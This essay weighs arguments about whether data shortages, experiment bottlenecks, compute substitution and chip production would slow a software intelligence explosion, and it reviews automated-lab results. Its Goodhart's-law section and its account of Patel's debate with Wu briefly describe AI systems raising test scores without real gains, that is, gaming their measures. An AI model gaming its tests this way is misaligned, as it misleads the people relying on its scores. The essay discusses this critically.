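In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that nobody gets good at solving problems without a supply of those problems to practise on. He thinks that for most skills, the only supply is slow and expensive work in the real world. He doesn't expect a data centre full of brilliant AI researchers, cut off from the economy, to cure Alzheimer's disease or manage a large company.

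His evidence is how uneven AI's abilities are. Models could outscore Stanford law graduates on the American bar exam but still lose at tic-tac-toe. AI companies fill such gaps with training environments, simulated tasks that reward a model for succeeding. According to Reed, Mechanize, a company that builds these environments, says one engineer spends a week on each to fix a single observed failure.

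Reed thinks models learned programming so well because the internet is full of programs. A program is text, so a model that can predict the text of a good program can write one. For most other jobs, the internet has descriptions and advice but no record of anybody doing the work. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. He guesses that without the internet, teaching AI to program would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and he thinks AI companies face the same lack of data for most kinds of work.

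A common answer is that AI will become more sample-efficient, needing less data or practice to reach a given level of skill. Reed replies that this doesn't help if the relevant data don't exist. He also doubts that simulation can supply such data, especially when the data depend on how people respond. For example, nobody knows how many customers will buy a new product until somebody offers it. Reed credits this idea to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that markets bring together knowledge no central planner could collect.

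Reed's reply on sample efficiency is weaker than it looks, because every beginner starts with no data. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* points out that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Reed is right that even this learner has to practise, but an AI that needed 20 hours could get them in its first week on the job. An AI that needed a million hours could get them only if a company had already put it to work in many places.

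### Goodhart's law

Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, usually put as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) includes the economist Charles Goodhart's original version, which was that statistical patterns tend to collapse once somebody uses them for control. Suppose a call centre's best staff finish calls quickly because they know the answers, so the manager starts paying a bonus for short calls. Staff who don't know the answers then cut customers off, and calls get shorter while the service gets worse.

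Reed expects something similar from an isolated AI that improves itself against tests. Its scores would rise, but its ability to do the work might not. His example is SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix problems in real software projects. The projects' maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. A test of how well a model would perform as US president would presumably be a much worse measure of ability.

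The SWE-bench result shows that a test can make a model look about twice as good as it is. That alone wouldn't undermine a search for better training methods, because the search only requires knowing which of two models is better. But Reed adds that companies can raise SWE-bench scores without maintainers accepting more of the solutions, in which case even the comparison is unreliable.

### Trained networks and learning algorithms

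In his September 2026 Forethought essay, Davidson accepts that trained networks transfer badly between fields. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the learning algorithm behind AlphaZero, the procedure that turns practice games into skill, can master either game with practice. Researchers developed the transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved to suit hunting on the savannah, and people now use the same brains for string theory.

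In Davidson's view, AI researchers would therefore first find a learning algorithm that needs no more experience than a person does. A company would then give that algorithm some experience of each job, rather than putting a network trained for AI research straight to work in a hospital.

Today's algorithms need far more data to learn than people do. Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel estimates that people take in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while leading models train on tens or hundreds of trillions, up to about a million times as many. Larger networks alone can't close the gap. The standard formula for a model's loss has one term that depends on the number of parameters and another that depends on the amount of data, so adding parameters can shrink only the first. Patel calculates that even infinitely many parameters would cut the data needed for a given loss only about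 tenfold.

Reed also doubts that AI companies have improved learning algorithms much. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which discusses work he relies on, suggests that better data may account for most past progress in software. For Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, tested this by training small models with different combinations of training methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Newer data cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and newer methods cut it by a factor of 3.7.

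This gives Reed some support, but the experiment measured savings in computing power, not in data. Its largest runs also used only a fortieth of the computation used to train Michael Hla's small model of pre-1900 text, and some methods help much more at larger scales. Much of the improvement in data came from better ways to filter web pages. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt told Patel that automated researchers could find such improvements by trial and error. However, they couldn't use a filter to recover information about work that nobody had recorded.

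### Quantity, quality and coverage

Davidson divides data shortages into three kinds, a scheme he credits to Herbie Bradley, whose posts also influenced Reed. A company lacks quantity if it needs more examples of a kind it already has, such as encyclopedia articles. It lacks quality if its examples show a skill at too low a level, such as students' solutions when it needs an expert's. It lacks coverage if its examples leave out a skill. For instance, it might have thousands of finished financial spreadsheets but nothing showing how anyone built one. Reed's argument is mainly about coverage.

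Davidson concedes that two shortages would slow the software intelligence explosion. One is a shortage of high-quality data, which becomes a problem once AI is better than the best human experts. Until then, companies can improve their data by drawing on human expertise, and OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its systems to learn from. After that, AI has to create better examples than any that exist, perhaps by thinking for longer or by practising on problems whose answers it can check.

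Training data is scarce for techniques that AI has newly invented. Today's models understand the transformer from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that people wrote, but nobody has written any for a technique that an AI invented last week. An AI might therefore match human researchers on methods that people developed but fall behind them on methods it invented itself. Davidson calls the resources needed to make up for this the "paradigm tax".

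He would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the length of the explosion, and he expects progress to keep accelerating despite them. Suppose it would otherwise take four months to get from human-level AI to somewhat better AI, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If each step took 50% longer, the first would take six months and the second only six weeks. The slowdown could be greater at the second step, as AI moved further from anything people had written about, but in this example that step would have to take over six times as long as it otherwise would to cancel the acceleration.

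A commenter on the Forethought newsletter argued that AI may need to learn from few examples, as people do, before an intelligence explosion can begin, because good judgement about research has to keep up with new techniques. If so, nobody could rely on the explosion to produce the efficient learning algorithm. Davidson answers a similar objection by saying that people would keep doing the parts of AI research with the least data until AI caught up.

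### Three hundred years of experience in four months

Even with an efficient learning algorithm, a company would still have to collect data on each job. Davidson estimates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore cameras, AI would have 300 years of experience of that job within four months (4,000 person-months is about 333 years). Covering a thousand jobs this way would take a million people.

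In a footnote, Reed accepts that an AI company could build factories and pay the workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. The recordings would supply much of what he finds missing, because they would show people doing the work. He still counts the need to do this as a limit on the explosion, because it would be expensive and would tie the company's progress to the real economy.

Three hundred years of recordings also differ from one very long career because each person appears for only four months. A recording of a wheat farmer from March to June might not include a harvest, and a recording of an engineer wouldn't show how well a bridge lasts. The recordings also show only what happened when a person acted. An AI would need practice or a very good simulation to learn the results of its own choices.

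The online magazine Transformer interviewed both men for its July 2026 article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. Reed imagined every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wearing a camera, narrating their work and helping the AI when it got stuck. He suspects that collecting enough data would take months and that the first attempt would fail. Developers would then have to learn how to use this new kind of data, and such delays could lengthen the explosion by several years. Davidson was more optimistic about data shortages in general, saying that "the market economy will find a way".

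Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training environments for AI companies, told Transformer that the work depends heavily on scarce human experts. He warned that anyone who rushed it would "just produce slop".

Davidson worries more that businesses will refuse to share their data, because knowledge of how they work often protects them from competitors. He describes an imaginary sandwich industry in which three companies each earn $1 a year. If all three sold their data to an AI company, the industry would earn $9, or $3 each. But if one held out, the industry would earn $5 and the holdout could take $4 of it. Each company would therefore do better by holding out while the others sold. Davidson isn't sure how realistic this is, and expects many businesses to accept a private model that works only for them. He guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn most work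 within a year of a software intelligence explosion.

Neither side has much evidence about how quickly an AI could turn such recordings into skill. That depends on the learning algorithm.

### Choosing an algorithm on digital tasks

Reed doubts that AI researchers in a data centre could tell which of two learning algorithms was better without a set of real problems to test them on. Davidson proposes that they develop algorithms on some digital tasks and test them on very different ones, such as the online game World of Warcraft, accounting software and old government computer systems. They would also test the algorithms on a few real-world tasks, and keep going until they found an algorithm that transferred well.

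This plan is less isolated than the data centre in Reed's essay. People still disagree about whether a few real-world tasks would be enough to choose an algorithm otherwise tuned on digital tasks.

Davidson's examples show that learning algorithms can transfer a long way, but none quite fits his plan. Chess and Go have exact rules that a computer can follow in millions of practice games. The transformer works for robots, but researchers had to try it on robots to find out. Designs that failed to transfer are also less likely to become famous. The brain transferred in the opposite direction, from physical life to abstract symbols. Davidson replies that evolution didn't select for transfer, while AI companies can measure it and adjust their algorithms. Reed points out that the brain evolved in response to a diverse set of problems.

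Researchers have studied this kind of transfer in simulation by having computers search for learning rules. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) describes a rule found using a very small set of toy environments that could also train agents to play complex Atari games, and was competitive there with rules designed by people. *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (2023) found that such rules still performed significantly worse in unfamiliar environments. Variety during the search seems to help, since searches in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021) found better algorithms when they used more training environments.

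People have also designed algorithms that transfer widely. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) introduced a version of their algorithm Dreamer that outperformed specialised methods on more than 150 tasks with the same settings. It also learned to collect diamonds in the video game *Minecraft* without human examples. Hafner and colleagues note, however, that existing algorithms usually need a lot of expert adjustment to work on a new kind of task.

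An algorithm could do well on all of these and still fail at physical work. It might have learned by making thousands of harmless mistakes in games that restart at once, whereas a robot that breaks a vase in a kitchen can't undo the damage. Developers could give mistakes lasting consequences in their simulations too, but they would have to know which features of the real world mattered.

*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie et al., 2026) provides the closest evidence from real robots. It tested three AI coding agents on Push-T, a task in which a robot has to push a T-shaped block into a marked position. Each agent wrote a program to control the robot, watched how it performed and revised it. All three solved the task in simulation, but two failed on the real robot. The paper attributes the two failures to friction, the robot's own movements and other conditions that vary from trial to trial.

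Xiao and colleagues then encouraged the agents to combine different ways of learning, including training neural networks, and to use feedback from real robots. The agents reached 99% success on tasks that included Push-T, putting pins into a box and cutting a zip tie, with up to eight retries allowed for each success. People had first helped them build systems that reset the scene and checked the result. The agents' notes on inserting pins later helped them fit graphics chips into a circuit board.

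Three agents and one task make a very small sample. Still, nothing in the simulation indicated that two of the three would fail, which is the problem Reed describes. But a real Push-T experiment takes only a few hours, so a company could run many tests of this kind. Testing how well an algorithm learns farming would take far longer.

Patel, whom Reed had cited as holding a similar view, changed his mind in November. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Cindy Wu objected that most of the work is finding measures that AI can improve without gaming them. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answered that good measures exist, such as a model's loss on unseen text or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He added that the methods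 developers first used to build reasoning models for school mathematics and simple programming problems proved useful in many other areas.

All the measures Patel lists are digital, so they don't establish whether the same algorithms would learn physical work well. He also grants that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do his video editor's job. Video editing doesn't require a robot, so lacking a body can't be the only reason AI fails to learn a job.

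### An experiment that could decide between them

Suppose independent examiners choose 20 physical tasks, such as folding shirts, wiring plugs and filling test tubes, and keep them secret. Three teams of AI researchers with equal computing power each develop a learning algorithm. One team uses only digital tasks, another adds five physical tasks, and the last adds 200. The examiners then give all three algorithms the same starting network and identical robots, and count how many hours of practice each needs to match a trained person on the secret tasks. With different starting networks, an algorithm might need less practice only because its network was already more capable.

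These made-up results show what each side would expect:

| Tasks used to develop the algorithm | Hours of practice if Davidson is right | Hours of practice if Reed is right |
|---|---|---|
| Digital only | 30 | 2,000 |
| Digital and 5 physical | 20 | 1,500 |
| Digital and 200 physical | 15 | 100 |

The examiners should also compare many algorithms developed using only digital tasks. If those that learn new games fastest also learn physical tasks fastest, researchers in a data centre can judge an algorithm well without a robot. Testing Reed's point about markets would require some secret tasks that involve people who can respond as they like, such as running a stall whose customers can shop elsewhere.

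A much rougher comparison may be possible in 2027. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil predicts that by then AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, an online games shop, and control robots that do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. To make the comparison, researchers would need to know how much the AI had practised each game and folding laundry.

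## How far slow physical steps hold back fast research

Even an AI that could do every job in a laboratory would have to wait for some experiments to finish. How much this slows research depends on how much of a project's time is spent waiting, and on whether better thinking can reduce the number of experiments.

### The slow-step formula

Suppose that a share *s* of a project's time can't be shortened and that everything else runs *k* times faster. A project that used to take one year now takes *s* + (1 − *s*)/*k* years, so the speed-up is

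1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*).

However large *k* becomes, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/*s*. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) cites it as a hard limit on what a computer can gain by doing many things at once.

If experiments take up a fifth of a project and the rest runs 100 times faster, the whole project runs 1/(0.2 + 0.008), or about 4.8, times faster. Making the rest a million times faster would raise this only to about 5. At that point experiments take up nearly all of the remaining time, so reducing their number helps far more. If better thinking cuts the number of slow experiments to a quarter, they take up only 0.05 of the original project time, and the speed-up rises to about 17 with the rest running 100 times faster.

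AI systems are already getting better at this in their own field. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research problems. The models and experts designed the experiments, and a separate AI agent wrote the code and ran them on a single chip. The best expert on each problem needed 2.3 times as much chip time as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). In the example above, cutting the time spent on experiments by that factor would raise the speed-up from 4.8 to about 10.5. The problems all had quick, clear feedback, so models may do worse on messier research.

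In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) reviewed published results and estimated that future AI could speed up cognitive tasks in biomedical research by up to 100 times and physical tasks by up to 25 times. At those rates, a project split equally between the two would run 40 times faster. If a tenth of the project's original time went on something nobody can shorten, such as waiting for a tumour to grow, and the rest were split equally, the speed-up would fall to about 8 times. The eight senior researchers they consulted doubted that AI would greatly speed up the design and running of experiments.

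### Experiments that depend on one another

More equipment doesn't shorten a chain of experiments in which each depends on the last. If ten such tests take a month each, the chain takes ten months however many test benches a laboratory has. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes the related point that a company could easily run 20 times as many AI researchers, but that doing so would speed up only the cognitive part of the work.

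A lab with enough benches can run tests at the same time instead of one after another if the experimenter can list every possible next test in advance. Suppose a chemist wants to know the highest voltage that an electrolyte can withstand. Each test takes a month and shows whether the answer lies above or below one voltage, so ten tests in a row can narrow the range to 1/1,024 of its original width in ten months. The chemist could get the same answer in one month by testing 1,023 voltages at once, but that takes about a hundred times as many tests. This method fails if the first test reveals an unexpected chemical reaction, because the chemist has to understand the reaction before deciding what to test next.

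The same is true of chips. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a longer run allows more rounds of learning from results, whereas a larger cluster only allows more experiments in each round.

### Trading computing power for thought

The slow-step formula treats the amount of waiting as fixed, but researchers can sometimes think harder and run fewer experiments. Economists describe this kind of trade with a production function, which gives the output from any combination of inputs. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply a common one to AI research:

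*F* = [*γK*^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − *γ*)*L*^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1)).

*F* is the effective research effort, *K* is the computing power available for experiments, and *L* is the research labour of people and AI. *γ* sets how much weight computing power has. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour can replace computing power. In Tadepalli's model, which leaves out the computing power that experiments need, σ instead measures how easily one research task can make up for another.

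If σ is 0.5, the production function becomes 1/(*γ*/*K* + (1 − *γ*)/*L*). With computing power held at 1 and labour multiplied by *k*, this is the slow-step formula, with *γ* in place of *s*.

Research effort has a ceiling if σ is below 1, but not if σ is 1 or more. When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ − 1)/σ is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows. Research effort then approaches *γ*^(σ/(σ − 1)) × *K*, which depends only on computing power.

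The table shows how many times faster research would go with more labour and the same computing power, if the two inputs have equal weight:

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No limit |

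With ten times the labour, the value of σ makes little difference. With 100,000 times the labour, it matters more than almost anything else.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports that estimates for labour and capital in the wider economy correspond to a σ between about 0.45 and 0.87, which would put the ceiling between 2 and 100 times the current pace. Forethought doubts that these figures carry over to AI research. The studies behind them typically covered cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, and they measured the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. AI researchers could also run smaller experiments or stop unpromising ones early, options that a washing machine factory doesn't have. For these reasons, and partly from conversations with AI researchers, Forethought judges a ceiling below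 ten times the current pace implausible.

### Two conflicting estimates

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ directly. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years from 2014 to 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. For each observation, they estimated the number of staff, average pay, the computing power used for research and the price of renting chips.

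The method assumes that companies buy the cheapest mix of inputs that will do the job. If computing power becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, a company should use σ% more of it per researcher. Over the period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies used far more of it per researcher. This gave a σ of 2.58, which means that research labour can easily replace computing power.

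The second version of the model counts experiments instead of computing power. As leading AI models grow, an experiment close to their size needs more chips, and its cost has risen faster than wages. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers without adding large experiments would produce no extra progress.

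Both estimates rely on weak data. Whitfill and Wu assumed, from one reported figure for OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments a company could run, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments took 90% of the computing power used for research and development and final training runs took only 10%.

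The first estimate of σ also depends on how the price of computing power is calculated. It fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu used a different method. This matters because, if σ is below 1, software progress on a fixed stock of chips can't keep accelerating unless it would do so even with a constant number of human researchers, which they consider fairly implausible.

Later work has not settled the question. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and suggest that AI companies give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also notes that nobody has publicly established how far computing power limits this research.

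### Whether small experiments are enough

The two estimates differ mainly over whether researchers need experiments close to the size of leading models. Forethought argues from history that they don't. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of experiments near that size must have fallen, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence against a σ of zero, because if σ were zero, extra researchers could not have made up for the missing experiments. It is weaker evidence against a σ of 0.7, since the number of researchers also grew quickly.

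MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that most of the past decade's efficiency gains in the main stage of training came from innovations that help more as computing power grows. Most of the other innovations tested had small effects, which together improved training efficiency by less than a factor of ten. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson's guest article for Epoch AI, treats this dependence on scale as a central question for a software intelligence explosion, because researchers may be unable to recognise the best ideas without large experiments.

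Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute. Suppose a company has 100 units of training compute. Raising algorithm quality from 10 to 100 makes its AI ten times more capable, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more chips.

They also suggest that past experience might mislead because companies expected to have more chips each year, and so had good reason to look for methods that work best at large scale. If the supply of chips stopped growing, companies would look for different methods. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the finding can support an argument for or against a software intelligence explosion, depending on one's other assumptions.

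AI systems that do research also compete with their experiments for chips. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. More efficient software eases this competition by letting a company run more AI researchers and more experiments of a given capability on the same chips.

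### From chip design to finished chip

More chips would raise the limit, but making them requires physical work. Engineers first describe the circuit's logic in code. They simulate the circuit to find mistakes, then use software to lay out its transistors and wires and check that signals arrive on time. A factory builds the circuit on a silicon wafer, layer by layer. After the chips are cut out and packaged, engineers test them with real programs and at different voltages and temperatures.

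In *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026), a hypothetical project divides its time among these stages. Wang also cites industry figures from 2021, when making a wafer took about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced chips. If manufacture, packaging and factory tests took 20 weeks, Wang's shares would give a project of 100 weeks:

| Stage | Weeks | What mainly sets the time |
|---|---|---|
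| Specification and logic design | 15 | People |
| Simulation and correcting mistakes | 35 | People and computers |
| Layout and physical checks | 20 | People and computers |
| Manufacture, packaging and factory tests | 20 | The process, and queues for machines |
| Testing the finished design | 10 | People, and the length of stress tests |

If AI made the first three stages almost instant, the project would take 30 weeks and run 3.3 times faster. This estimate is optimistic because large simulations take computing time. Wang's middle scenario, which assumes smaller gains at every stage, gives a speed-up of only about 1.5 times.

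Companies report that some stages of chip development have become much faster, but the wafer still spends months in the factory afterwards. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, says one customer cut its checking process from five weeks to less than a day. Nvidia, TSMC and the software company Synopsys reported running some calculations for masks, the stencils that carry a chip's pattern, 40 to 60 times faster.

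AI could also save time by preventing mistakes that engineers discover only after manufacture. In a 2024 industry survey that Wang cites, only 14% of chip projects succeeded with their first manufactured version. Suppose the 100-week project needs a complete second round of manufacture and testing, which extends it to 130 weeks, ignoring the time needed to correct the design. Instant design work would cut this to 60 weeks. If AI also got the design right the first time, the project would take 30 weeks, less than a quarter of the 130 weeks.

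### Factories and data centres

Volume production can begin soon after testing if a suitable factory has room, but otherwise the wait is much longer. SemiWiki quotes C. C. Wei, the head of TSMC, as saying that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full production, with "no shortcuts".

Much of the construction time depends on how quickly people work. Wei blamed slow environmental permits and a shortage of skilled construction workers for delays in the United States, according to Quartz (2026). Faster permits and robots that could do construction work would help reduce these delays.

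The second wait depends more on the manufacturing process. Engineers have to adjust a new production line until enough of its chips work. They can check some steps on unfinished wafers, but a change they can judge only from a finished chip takes 14 to 20 weeks to test. If each such change depends on the result of the last, they can make only about three a year. An AI might choose better changes, but each wafer would still take as long to make.

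TSMC has already set much of its capacity for the next two years. It planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, up from about $41 billion in 2025. Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs* reports that new plants for its advanced 3-nanometre chips should open in Taiwan in the first half of 2027, in the United States in the second half, and in Japan in 2028. Tom's Hardware reports that customers have already bought all the Arizona site's output through 2027. TSMC is also converting equipment used for an older generation of chips, which adds some capacity without a new factory.

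Data centres can be much quicker to build. In 2024 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, set up a data centre with 100,000 AI chips in a former factory in Memphis in 122 days. Large new sites usually take a year or more, and connecting them to the electricity grid can take longer than building them. These waits depend mostly on how quickly people act. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

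### The memory shortage of 2026

An AI chip needs fast memory to hold a model's parameters while it works, so a memory shortage can delay a data centre that has plenty of processors. In 2026, AI companies' demand for memory outgrew supply. TSMC's Wei said in June that demand had surged too suddenly for suppliers to adapt, creating bottlenecks everywhere (Washinmura, *TSMC's Wei*, 2026). He expected supply and demand to balance eventually, and said the shortage wouldn't be painful for three years in a row.

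Memory makers can't quickly build new plants, but they can sell more of their output to AI companies and less to other buyers. Washinmura reports Wei's suggestion that manufacturers could respond by putting less memory in each device.

This kind of substitution works quickly, but only until AI companies have taken over all of the existing supply. If they already had half, taking the rest would only double their share. Developers can also use software to reduce the memory a model needs, for example by storing each parameter with fewer digits, usually with a small loss of accuracy.

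### How far software could run on existing chips

A software intelligence explosion could use the chips already installed and any that existing factories delivered, so it wouldn't have to wait for a new factory. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year.

They also assume that better software cuts the computing power needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. Epoch AI thinks the true reduction could be tenfold or more a year. At the slower rate, software would take about ten and a half years to improve 100,000-fold. Forethought gives a 10% to 40% chance that AI could eventually do this in less than a year without more hardware.

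Progress would have to average more than ten times its normal pace, which is possible in the production function with equal weights only if σ is above about 0.77. If software normally improves tenfold a year, progress would have to average five times its normal pace, which requires σ above about 0.70. Both figures leave out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which the parameter *r* describes, so the true requirement is stricter.

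We can't tell which values of σ are too low from the doubled pace that METR measured at Anthropic, because Anthropic was adding computing power at the same time. Cunningham and colleagues also doubt that the feedback is strong enough yet for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They calculate that it would be if each additional point on a standard index of AI capabilities raised research productivity by at least 15%. Even a survey of Anthropic's staff, whose answers probably overstate the gain, implies only about 9%, although Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is rising.

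A speed-up of two to five times on existing chips seems realistic, because it requires a σ of only about 0.7 and past progress suggests that σ is not near zero. A speed-up of ten times or more is possible, but the evidence doesn't show whether AI research can substitute thought for experiments easily enough to reach it.

If AI sustained ten times the slower rate, software would improve by 13 orders of magnitude in about 2.7 years, reaching the limit that Davidson and colleagues estimated. A chip factory begun on the first day would probably not yet be at full production. If σ were 0.5, software could progress at most twice as fast as before, and the same improvement would take at least 13 years. New chips would then matter almost from the start, and factory construction would limit AI progress for years.

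## Experiments run by AI in automated laboratories

Most physical experiments are much quicker than building a chip factory. A chemical reaction may take hours and a cell culture days, but getting results can take far longer because people have to prepare samples, load machines and interpret the data. In an automated laboratory, software chooses the experiments, machines run them, and the software uses the results to choose the next ones.

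*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kevin Kelly's *Thinkism*, lists four ways to speed up experimental research. Researchers can run each experiment faster, learn more from each one, run many at once, or choose more useful ones.

### Four ways to speed up experiments

Shrinking an experiment can make it faster. The essay suggests that a researcher could drop a cell-sized grain of diamond inside a tiny vacuum chamber instead of dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa. A fall of one millimetre takes about 0.014 seconds, roughly 240 times less than a fall from the top of the tower. Shrinking saves time when something has to travel, mix or heat up, but it doesn't make a cell divide sooner. The essay suggests building chemical networks that imitate a cell's processes at higher speed. Biologists would have to check these networks against real cells, so Kelly's objection to simulations applies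 to them too.

Better sensors get more out of each experiment. They might reveal from ten cells what would otherwise take a million.

The essay's example of running many experiments at once is a machine that tests 1,536 compounds together, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. The drug company Recursion now runs up to 2.2 million experiments a week on 1,536-well plates, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* Several of its drug candidates have reached clinical trials, where running more experiments at once in the lab can't make patients respond sooner.

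The essay's boldest suggestion is that a more intelligent researcher might need only ten experiments where another would need a thousand, but it gives no example of a reduction that large. Choosing experiments better would help most where each experiment builds on the last.

### How an automated laboratory works

The biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks runs an automated laboratory in Boston that consists of modular carts. Each cart holds one instrument, such as a centrifuge or an incubator, and a robot arm that moves samples between the instrument and a track linking the carts. The samples sit in plastic plates with 384 small wells.

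An experiment begins as a file that lists what should go into each well of a plate. A program checks that the ingredients are available and the volumes fit, and rejects designs that the machines can't carry out. Other software turns the file into instructions for the carts. Machines dispense the liquids, robot arms move the plate to an incubator and later to a reader, and the reader measures how brightly each well glows. The measurements go back to the program that designed the plate, so it can design the next one.

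That program can be a statistical model that predicts each candidate's result and the uncertainty of that prediction, as in the battery search by Ma and colleagues. A common method is to choose the experiment with the highest expected improvement. If *y* is the result of the next experiment and *b* is the best result so far, the expected improvement is the average of max(0, *y* − *b*) over the model's predicted distribution of *y*.

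Suppose the best recipe so far yields 10 grams. Recipe A will almost certainly yield 10.2, while recipe B is equally likely to yield 7 or 12. B has the lower average yield, at 9.5 grams, but its expected improvement is 1 gram, compared with 0.2 for A. The laboratory should try B, because it can return to the old recipe if B fails.

Researchers who want an explanation need a different rule for choosing experiments. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the task as finding an experiment whose possible outcomes distinguish a hypothesis from its alternatives. Suppose a battery failure has four equally likely possible causes. A test that separates them into two pairs always leaves two. A test that separates one cause from the other three leaves 2.5 on average, so it is slightly less informative. But if the first test takes a month and the second takes a day, the laboratory should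 start with the one-day test.

A small trial run can also show whether a long experiment is worth doing. *Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research* (2026) introduces a system that first looks for the answer in past experiments and runs a pilot only if it isn't there. The system was designed for computational research, but the approach could save more time where a full experiment takes months.

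A language model can choose experiments by reasoning in words, and it may suggest an ingredient that nobody listed, but it is still limited by what the laboratory can do. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* notes that existing systems usually choose from a small set of actions people have defined, and describes inventing a new kind of measurement as a much harder problem.

### Thousands of mixtures at once

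OpenAI connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's laboratory to work on cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell contents instead of in living cells. GPT-5 had to find cheaper mixtures for making one fluorescent protein. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that the best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the previous record of $698.

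The project took six months and had six rounds:

| Round | Plates | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | GPT-5 started without any results, and staff altered some ingredients so that the machines could dispense them accurately |
| 2 | 32 | GPT-5 received the results of the first round |
| 3 | 64 | Staff began adding ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | GPT-5 got internet access, analysis software and a paper on the previous record, and staff improved the DNA and cell extract |
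| 5 | 62 | No major change |
| 6 | 128 | The team selected designs with a scoring guide written by experts |

Most of the speed came from running many experiments at once. The six rounds tested about 29,500 different mixtures. At 20 hours each, running them one after another would have taken 67 years.

It is harder to tell how much GPT-5's choices helped. Performance jumped in the fourth round, when GPT-5 gained new tools and information, but staff had also improved two of the main ingredients by then. The project didn't compare GPT-5 with an ordinary optimisation program that designed the same number of mixtures. In the first three rounds, another language model scored the designs to decide which to run, but some of the best mixtures had low scores.

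There is some evidence that GPT-5 had good judgement. Before it saw the paper on the previous record, it suggested several of the ingredients that had been critical to that record.

Ginkgo's staff prepared and loaded the ingredients, wrote the instructions that the carts followed, and fixed problems. In the first round, GPT-5 wrote in its notes that wells with the same mixture were giving very different results. Staff then tested the liquids by hand and changed several of them. GPT-5 made few serious mistakes, with basic design errors in only two of 480 plates. In one case, a unit conversion mistake left the wells with sugars but none of the other added ingredients needed to make protein.

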